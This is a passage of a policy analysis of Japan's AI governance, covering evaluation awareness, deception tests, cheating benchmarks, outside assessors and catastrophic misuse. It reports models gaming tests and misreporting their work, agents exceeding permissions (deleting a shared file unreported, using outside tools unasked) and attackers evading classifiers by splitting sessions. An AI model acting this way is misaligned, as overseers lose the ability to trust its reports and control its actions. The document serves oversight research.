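2. when the Japanese government learned of it;
3. when the government took its first useful step;
4. when anyone could obtain a model with the same capability.

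For Mythos, the government took its first step by 19 May, and the last date probably fell between August and November. The first date is not public. If the government regularly acts well before the last date, including for companies that dislike publicity, supporters are right that short cycles are fast enough. If most of the delay falls between the first two dates, the government could still be late even if it revised its guidelines every week. Developers' incident reports and risk summaries in California and the EU could begin to supply the missing dates, if officials there share these documents with Japan.

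Japan's AISI could also check how well it detects new capabilities by examining several new models before seeing their developers' findings, then comparing the results. If it kept missing serious capabilities that the developers had noticed, the government would know that it still depended on developers to report them. If it found some that the developers had missed, Japan could offer such findings in return for earlier access.

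## Whether safety can be judged when models behave deceptively

Early access to a model helps a regulator only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. Deceptive behaviour undermines that assumption. A model may report work it has not done, or follow the rules more carefully when a situation looks like a test. Either behaviour gives the regulator false evidence, whether or not the model has anything like a human motive.

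Deceptive models are especially a problem for goal-based regulation. An inspector can check from records whether a company ran a required test or kept its test computers off the internet, even if the model misleads people. To check whether a model meets a goal such as "do not mislead users", the inspector has to rely on the model's behaviour, usually as measured by the developer. The developer chooses the tests, profits from a good result and decides what to publish, much as banks under Basel II supplied the estimates used to set their own capital requirements. A prescriptive rule that sets a maximum score on a behavioural test has the same weakness, so replacing goals with rules would not solve the problem by itself.

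Soft law makes the developer's side of the problem worse, since nobody can compel a company to hand over bad results. Frequent revision does little for either side. In METI's cycle, a poor evaluation leads to a new design, so a model that wrongly passes leads to no change.

### Two sums about testing

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of cases and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, they can be 95% confident that

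p < 3 ÷ n, approximately.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. This estimate also assumes that the tests are independent. If a model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, 3,000 runs of 25 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 25 tests, which would only show that the failure rate is below about 11%.

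The second sum allows for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model recognises a share q of its tests and behaves well in all of those, testers see a failure rate of

p × (1 − q).

If a model misbehaves 4% of the time but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will record a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the true rate. In 1,000 tests, it would behave well in the 900 it recognises and misbehave in four of the other 100.

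| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate testers see, if the true rate is 4% | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 74 |
| Half | 2% | 149 |
| 90% | 0.4% | 748 |
| 99% | 0.04% | About 7,500 |

If a model recognises nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean results put the true rate below about 1%, ten times the limit from the first calculation. Running more tests of the same kind lowers both limits, but the true rate can still be ten times the rate the testers observe. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, since a model may misbehave even in a test it recognises. An artificial scenario can also provoke misconduct that would never occur in ordinary use, making the model look worse than it is.

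### Covert behaviour and evaluation awareness

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint experiment on "covert actions", in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason through written rules against covert actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

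The researchers also found that the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. By the second calculation, awareness alone could explain the entire drop in o3's covert actions only if the trained model recognised about 97% of its tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the experiment does not show how much, and both models are old by the standards of December 2026.

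The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Developers report similar findings in system cards, the documents they publish about testing a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 automated audit sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card. The model improved on nearly every measure of safety and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want), but its evaluation awareness was also about 30% higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6. How much such a rise lowers the failure rate that testers see depends on the starting level. Suppose a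 model passes every test it recognises. If the share of tests it recognises rose from 10% to 13%, the observed failure rate would fall by only about 3%. If the share rose from 60% to 78%, the rate would fall by almost half, even though the model behaved no better outside those tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison is more useful than most because tasks taken from real work may be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the work's limits, noting that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

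The card measures awareness by looking for written reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor the model. A model that recognised a test but didn't write that down would count as unaware, so the figures are minimums. According to Transformer, OpenAI also wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### What cheating rates measure

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The tracker covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant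 five times.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for intervals of that size to explain.

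Cheating and deception overlap, but they are different. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion exceeded what the agent was allowed to do, and the missing report gave people a false impression of what had happened. An agent that openly took a forbidden shortcut would have cheated without deceiving anyone, and a model can mislead a user without cheating.

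The tracker is better at identifying unreliable models than at certifying reliable ones, because a model can lower its score by behaving well when it recognises a test. A model with a true rate of 8% would score 0.8% if it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well on those. Evaluation awareness cannot explain away a score of 62.8% like this. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This should stop models from learning the answers, but a model might still recognise the style of a test. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

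Britain's AISI came closer to measuring deception in July 2026. In its cyber tests, it counted a model as cheating when the model left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated without being prompted to, and that when asked about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some of those answers may reflect a poor understanding of the rules, but they show that a regulator cannot find out what a model did by asking it. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats its counts as minimums, since that model may have missed cases.

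Estimates of how often models cheat can vary greatly with the method used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from the same family of tasks. Part of the difference arises because NIST divided by all logs, while Kouremetis divided by successful runs. As a share of all attempts, Kouremetis's figure is still about 15%. Telling models not to cheat and threatening them with failure greatly reduced cheating overall, but increased it in four models.

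Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model could therefore earn a low score like GPT-6.2 Astra's and still behave badly in a team, even if it had not recognised that it was being tested.

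### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *The Wall Street Journal*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

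Supporters of self-regulation can count this as a success. The company looked for deceptive behaviour, found it and gave up a product it had been about to launch. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and says it kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August while it set stricter requirements. Japanese officials had no power to order any of these steps.

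Critics can still object that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have decided otherwise. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 it described some of its internal safety practices as going beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), and it is free to drop those practices. Developers also differ over when to slow down. Shortly before OpenAI paused some work in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no good way to check.

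The case is hard to interpret because OpenAI made its decision after a summer of bad publicity about escaped agents, with a stock market listing in prospect and California taking a closer interest in the company. A developer under less scrutiny might have released the model. The decision still shows that internal tests can detect some deceptive behaviour, at least when a model misreports ordinary work, but it provides little evidence about whether they would detect deception by a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

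OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the low cheating rate Gray Swan found suggests that the delay was worthwhile. But a developer that keeps retraining until the model does well on its tests may get a more honest model or one that is better at recognising tests. Telling which requires evidence that the developer did not use in training.

### What to add to a goal

A regulator that keeps the goal can ask for better evidence about whether a model meets it.

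| Remedy | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | A judgement by people who do not profit from the release | Models may recognise their tests too |
| Disclosure of test methods | A way to see how hard the tests were and to recount the results | Published test questions can end up in training data |
| Whistleblower protection | News of results that a developer has left out | Staff can report only what they have noticed |
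| Incident reports | Evidence from real use | Nobody reports deception that has succeeded |
| Safety cases | An explicit argument that a regulator can attack | The developer selects the evidence |

Outside testers find much more when they have deep access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer can, failed. Outsiders can also publish what a company leaves out. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's report on the hack quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR's report did quote it.

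In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations place assessors inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms for examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour:

- For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They also see safety case documents and records of earlier tests.
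- OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce accepts no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions.
- Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

The last restriction is serious because the models that hacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. Some researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees.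 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise. Banks cannot choose their examiners or withhold files from them, and an AI regulator should insist on terms at least as strong.

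Disclosing the methods would have made the gap between 0.3% and 37.1% much less confusing. But publishing all the test questions would be a mistake, because future models could train on them. A developer could publish the number and type of tests, how it defines a failure and any overlap with training, and give the questions only to a regulator. Testers will also have to keep writing new scenarios as models learn to recognise the old ones, which is another reason for frequent revision.

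Employees may know that a company ran a test five times and reported the best result, but the OpenAI assessments give them a poor channel for reporting this. According to NPR, if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, although assessors can ask to speak to more people. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports about breaches of listed laws that carry criminal penalties or administrative fines. The AI Promotion Act carries neither, so an employee who revealed that a developer had ignored the Act's guidelines would probably have no protection unless the developer had also broken another law.

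Incident reports can help address evaluation awareness by showing how a model behaves in ordinary work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is reassuring about the agents METR has studied, but the list cannot include deception that nobody noticed. Some of the incidents come from METR's own evaluations rather than ordinary work, and the reporting duties in existing laws are too narrow to supply many others.

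Safety cases are useful mainly because they require a developer to explain why its tests deserve trust. A developer that reported no failures in 3,000 tests would also have to say how often the model recognised that it was being tested, how the developer knows this, and what would happen if that estimate were wrong. A regulator with enough expert staff could reject a weak argument without proving that the model was dangerous, which helps when such proof may be impossible to obtain.

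Japan could ask for all five remedies through guidelines, and some developers would agree. OpenAI supports industry-led standards "with or without government support". But the remedies matter most for a developer that has something to hide, and such a developer can decline a request. The case for binding law here is therefore strongest for access, honest disclosure and protection of staff, while the goal itself can stay general.

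### How to find out whether tests mislead

A regulator could compare how often a model misbehaves in tests and in real use on the same kinds of task. If misbehaviour appeared in 4% of real tasks but 0.4% of tests, and recognition explained the difference, the second sum would give

q = 1 − (0.4 ÷ 4) = 0.9.

Developers hold the records needed to judge the safety of models that behave deceptively, and an outside body would have to examine those records under strict privacy rules. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks is a step toward this, although OpenAI ran it and judged the results itself.

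Testers' ability to detect deception also needs testing. A regulator could give testers a mixture of ordinary models and models that researchers had trained to deceive, without saying which were which, and count how many of the deceptive ones they identified. The experiment with four teams suggests that the result would depend heavily on how much access the testers had. The mixture would also have to include models that recognise tests, or the result would overstate the testers' ability.

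A regulator could require each developer to register its tests and release standard before seeing the results. After several releases, outsiders could see whether developers had held back models that failed, including when a rival had just launched a better product. That record would be much stronger evidence for self-regulation than the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is.

If models misbehaved as often in tests as in use, and testers found most of the deceptive models planted to test them, a regulator could reasonably judge developers by outcomes. Otherwise, it should rely more on limits that hold even when a model behaves deceptively, such as isolated test environments and restrictions on what an agent can access.

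## Whether the regime can prevent catastrophic misuse

METI built agile governance to learn from failure, but made an exception for extreme hazards such as nuclear power plants. Catastrophic misuse of AI probably belongs under the same exception, because the first attack could kill thousands of people or start an epidemic.

### Waiting for the first attack

Japan has learned about a weapon from attacks before. In June 1994, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995, they released it on the Tokyo subway and killed 14. Parliament responded quickly to the second attack, passing a special law against making, possessing or releasing sarin about a month later, but it had not done so after the first.

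A government can also learn very little from a long period without a catastrophic attack. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% each year, the chance of ten years without one is 99%. At 5% a year, it is still 60%. A decade without an attack would therefore hardly help officials distinguish a safe regime from one that is fifty times as dangerous.

Supporters of agile governance can fairly reply that a government can also learn from tests, smaller crimes and near misses. A near miss in October 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. Researchers had found several flaws in PHP in 2024, but these stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, developed working attacks. Two critical flaws could let a stranger run code on a server, according to the PHP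 Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

The researchers and the foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). But the wave of hacked websites that many expected did not come. Whittaker credits careful disclosure and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which an October patch had only partly repaired (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

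In 2024, assessors judged the flaws by what attackers could do at the time. Somebody has to revisit such judgements as AI improves, which is the purpose of METI's outer cycle. The PHP case therefore supports agile governance, provided that someone reports near misses and someone else acts on them.

### Who reports near misses

AI developers see most attempts to misuse their models, and they largely decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before. It also told the authorities about some of the cases. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily.

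Anthropic chose its most notable cases and withheld the countries, institutions and biological agents involved. It had good reasons for this, but outsiders can't tell from the report how common such attempts are or whether other developers see more of them. The July 2026 plan from Japan's Cabinet Office sets up a place to collect information on incidents but doesn't require anyone to supply it.

Officials could estimate how many attempts go unreported. Suppose a developer reports 40 attempts, outside investigators separately find 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The investigators found 30% of the developer's cases. If they also found 30% of all cases, the total is about

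40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists cover 58 different cases, so about 42 are missing from both. The real number missing would probably be higher, because both sides tend to find the careless offenders.

### Paying for harm or preventing it

METI wanted strict liability to give companies a reason to look for dangers that the rules had missed. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability after harm or regulation before it works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

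Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability, because developers understand their models better than officials do and can choose suitable precautions. Developers have less of an advantage when the risk is that a model helps someone build a weapon. A developer may not know what a terrorist group has already achieved or what help it still needs, while an intelligence agency might.

Ability to pay strongly favours regulation. Suppose a model creates a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

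0.1% × $2 trillion = $2 billion a year.

If the developer can pay at most $200 billion, its expected bill is

0.1% × $200 billion = $0.2 billion a year.

The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a firm "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (2005) finds that such parties take part in dangerous activities too often and with too little care. He examines a minimum asset requirement as a remedy, but hardly any company could show $2 trillion in assets.

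The chance of escaping a lawsuit also weakens liability, but it cuts the injurer's expected payment proportionally instead of capping it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw this distinction in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. The table compares a firm that can pay only $200 billion with one that could pay everything but has a one-in-ten chance of being sued successfully. Both start with an expected bill of $0.2 billion.

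| Safeguard | Yearly saving for society | Saving for the firm with a $200 billion limit | Saving for the firm that usually escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of an attack | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Halves the harm from an attack | $1 billion | Nothing | $0.1 billion |

A firm with limited assets gains nothing from making a catastrophe smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. A frontier developer could have both limited assets and a chance of avoiding a lawsuit, which together would reduce its expected bill to $20 million. It might well avoid a lawsuit, since an attacker may use several models and victims may be unable to prove which one contributed to the harm. Even under strict liability, they would have to trace the harm to the developer.

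These calculations leave out some incentives. Executives don't want to destroy their company or their reputation, and they may care about the victims. But those incentives existed before any liability law, and competition can weaken them.

A government must pay a regulator every year, while courts need to do little until someone sues. The cost of a regulator would be modest because there are only a few frontier developers. If 100 specialists cost $50 million a year, they would only have to reduce the expected harm in this example by 2.5% to be worth the money.

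So regulation suits catastrophic misuse better in two respects, since developers may be unable to pay for the harm and may escape a lawsuit. Cost and developers' knowledge slightly favour liability, and their knowledge is also a reason to let them choose their methods. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains that regulators don't know enough to reduce risk by the right amount. A sensible law could use both, with regulation for catastrophes and liability for harms that a company can pay for.

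### Cyberattacks

Misuse is best documented in hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which hackers used Claude to do much of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

Within a year, Anthropic found criminals and individuals using similar methods. One criminal group used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Suspected Russian spies had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic also examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

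OpenAI's reports are less alarming. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders mostly used AI to make existing methods more efficient. The companies' findings may differ because their reports have different dates, they have different users, or they look for different things, but nobody outside the companies has the records to check.

These cases involve spying, theft and extortion, which cause serious harm but leave time to learn from them. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it credits the models' safeguards for this. Criminals may also have had less access to these models, or less need for them. An attack that shut down hospitals or power supplies in many places at once would be much harder to learn from safely.

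### Biological weapons

The best public experiment on novices gave a reassuring result, but on models that are now old. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. (A classifier is a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers.)

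In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

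In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, re-examined a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used both the right pieces and the right method. The others had often gone wrong after bad advice from the AI. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower figure had made practical skill seem to be the main obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice.

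This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience to stop attackers. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find equipment and materials without being caught. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough. Newer tests cover more of the practical work. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes a simulated laboratory exercise on harmless organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*), but a simulation cannot show whether a person would succeed in a real laboratory.

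Anthropic's five cases involved working scientists, not novices. Some of the scientists had links to state programmes, and their research could have led to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. In a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, the company found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science. A rule aimed only at novices would miss cases like these, which are the hardest to judge.

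### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) describes a test result rather than an attack. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reports that drug-discovery software can propose 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when it is set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. An attacker would still have to make one of these molecules in quantity and deliver it.

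Two of Anthropic's five cases concerned toxins (poisons made by living things), which the biological and chemical weapons treaties both cover. Neither case is evidence of a weapon. The limited record may mean that chemical misuse is rare or that developers have published less about it.

### Safeguards on current models

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers, investigate suspicious accounts and limit who can use the most sensitive abilities. Anthropic describes a case in which these protections worked fairly well. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such requests on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical.

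The same report describes failures. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons got some of its requests through by hiding their purpose and splitting the work across sessions. The toxin research went largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones in such research, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

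Anthropic now offers its newest model in two versions. The general version, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Other developers may make different choices, and the AI Promotion Act does not require any of these protections.

### Open weights, foreign providers and determined criminals

Open-weight models are the biggest gap in any scheme that relies on developers. Anyone who downloads one can run it privately, change it and remove its safeguards. This breaks the inner cycle of agile governance, because a developer that finds a dangerous weakness can fix its own service but not the copies other people hold. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report was already running another model on an internal network while using Claude, and banning the researcher's Claude account did not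 affect that model.

Open-weight models also have benefits. Researchers can study them, and countries can use them without depending on a foreign company. Japan's Cabinet Office wants Japan to become a hub for trustworthy AI that includes such models. Britain's AI Security Institute found in cyber tests that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the same is true in other dangerous fields, safeguards on closed models mainly give defenders a little time. That time can help only if someone uses it, as happened with PHP.

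Attackers can also choose among foreign providers, so a Japanese goal that binds only some of them could move misuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. If one company blocks 99% of dangerous requests and another blocks 60%, an attacker with access to both will use the second. Anthropic found a reselling platform that served researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

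Goals for developers do not restrain people who have decided to commit a crime. Such users lie about their work, steal credentials and open new accounts. Developers can make this harder, but they can't search homes or seize pathogens.

### What Japanese law already covers

Japan's criminal law covers most of what an attacker would do. It punishes breaking into computers, making or spreading viruses, and disrupting a business through its computers. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man who had used generative AI to create a virus. Other statutes ban biological and chemical weapons, and the infectious diseases law restricts who may hold dangerous pathogens. These controls on materials are especially useful because they apply whichever model an attacker uses.

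Developers are harder to convict. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent to convict someone of helping with a crime. In 2011 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Isamu Kaneko, who wrote the file-sharing program Winny, because he lacked the intent to help users infringe copyright. A developer that published a general-purpose model could make a similar defence. Prosecutors could instead allege professional negligence causing death, but they would have to show that particular people could have foreseen the disaster. They failed to show this in the case against former executives of the Fukushima nuclear plant's operator, whose acquittals the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

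Sector laws mostly put duties on possible victims. A 2025 law on cyber defence, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. It also lets the police and the armed forces disable servers used in attacks. The law should help Japan respond, much as YATA-Shield did, but it does not require AI developers to test their models or report attempted misuse.

### Goals or fixed minimum measures

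A goal such as "do not give serious help to a weapon maker" is useful because safeguards have to change. A list of required safeguards written in 2025 would probably have concentrated on novices and known weapons, as Anthropic's classifier did, and missed the work on new toxins. But a goal also lets a careless developer decide that weak safeguards are enough, and the public may discover the mistake only after an attack.

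A few fixed measures would set a minimum without prescribing how to build a safeguard. A law could require developers to:

- check who is using their most sensitive biology and hacking functions;
- keep enough records to investigate suspected misuse;
- report serious attempts by a set deadline, even if they fail;
- let outside experts test a powerful model before anyone publishes its weights.

Each duty has drawbacks. Identity checks could delay honest scientists and push some towards open-weight models, and stored conversations could leak. These are good reasons to limit the measures to a few dangerous functions, but weaker reasons to rely on a voluntary goal, which a developer that attracts customers by blocking less has an incentive to ignore.

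Independent testers could find out how much difference fixed measures would make by sending the same secret set of dangerous requests to every major model. A legal minimum would add little if developers that choose their own methods all block nearly all the requests, but the weakest developers need one if results vary as widely as the cheating rates that Gray Swan found.

A new laboratory trial should compare 2026 models with their safeguards on and off, and include open-weight models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025. If the models gave novices little help even without safeguards, strict biology rules aimed at novices could wait. If the models helped novices a lot but safeguards removed most of that help, the law should require safeguards. If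 open-weight models helped just as much, the government would have to do more to control pathogens and synthetic DNA and to detect outbreaks early.

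## Japan's 2026 move towards binding duties and penalties

In the autumn of 2026, a Japanese government working group went from its first meeting to the outline of a bill in 30 days. The bill would add binding duties and penalties to the AI Promotion Act, but only for the most capable models and a few extreme risks. Critics of Japan's approach can cite the proposal as proof that soft law failed, while supporters can reply that agile governance corrected itself, as METI had intended.

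### Article 16 in practice

Article 16 lets the state question companies but sets no penalty for ignoring the questions. In November 2026 the working group wrote that some operators had not cooperated with the government's Article 16 inquiries, 日本時事新聞 reports. The group did not identify the companies or the inquiries. A small app maker may have ignored a questionnaire, or a leading developer may have refused to discuss its safety tests, which would be far more serious.

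The best-known dispute of the period involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. In January the Japanese government asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, to fix this, and X restricted the feature that month. But regulators in several other countries were pressing X at the same time, so the case does not show what a Japanese request can achieve alone. It is also unclear whether X was among the operators the working group had in mind.

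Everyone could see the images Grok produced, but only the developer sees its test results on biological weapons. A request for those depends much more on goodwill, and it has to succeed with every important developer. If there are five and each has a 90% chance of answering, the chance that all five answer is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

The working group discussed Article 16 at its first meeting, on 28 October. The minutes do not name the speakers. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), one view was that voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that some disclosure might now need binding law. Members also asked whether officials could use Article 16 to seek a report when harm was only threatened, because its clause on harmful cases is worded for situations where someone's rights have already been infringed. Another comment was that industry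 laws mostly regulate how people use AI, so no law covers a model that its developer is still building or experimenting with. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July were at that stage.

### From first meeting to bill in 30 days

The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. None of them represents a consumer or civil society group. The chair, George Shishido, was vice-chair of the METI study group that developed agile governance.

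- **28 October:** The group held its first meeting. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, said that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation no longer fitted the problem.
- **9 November:** Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules.
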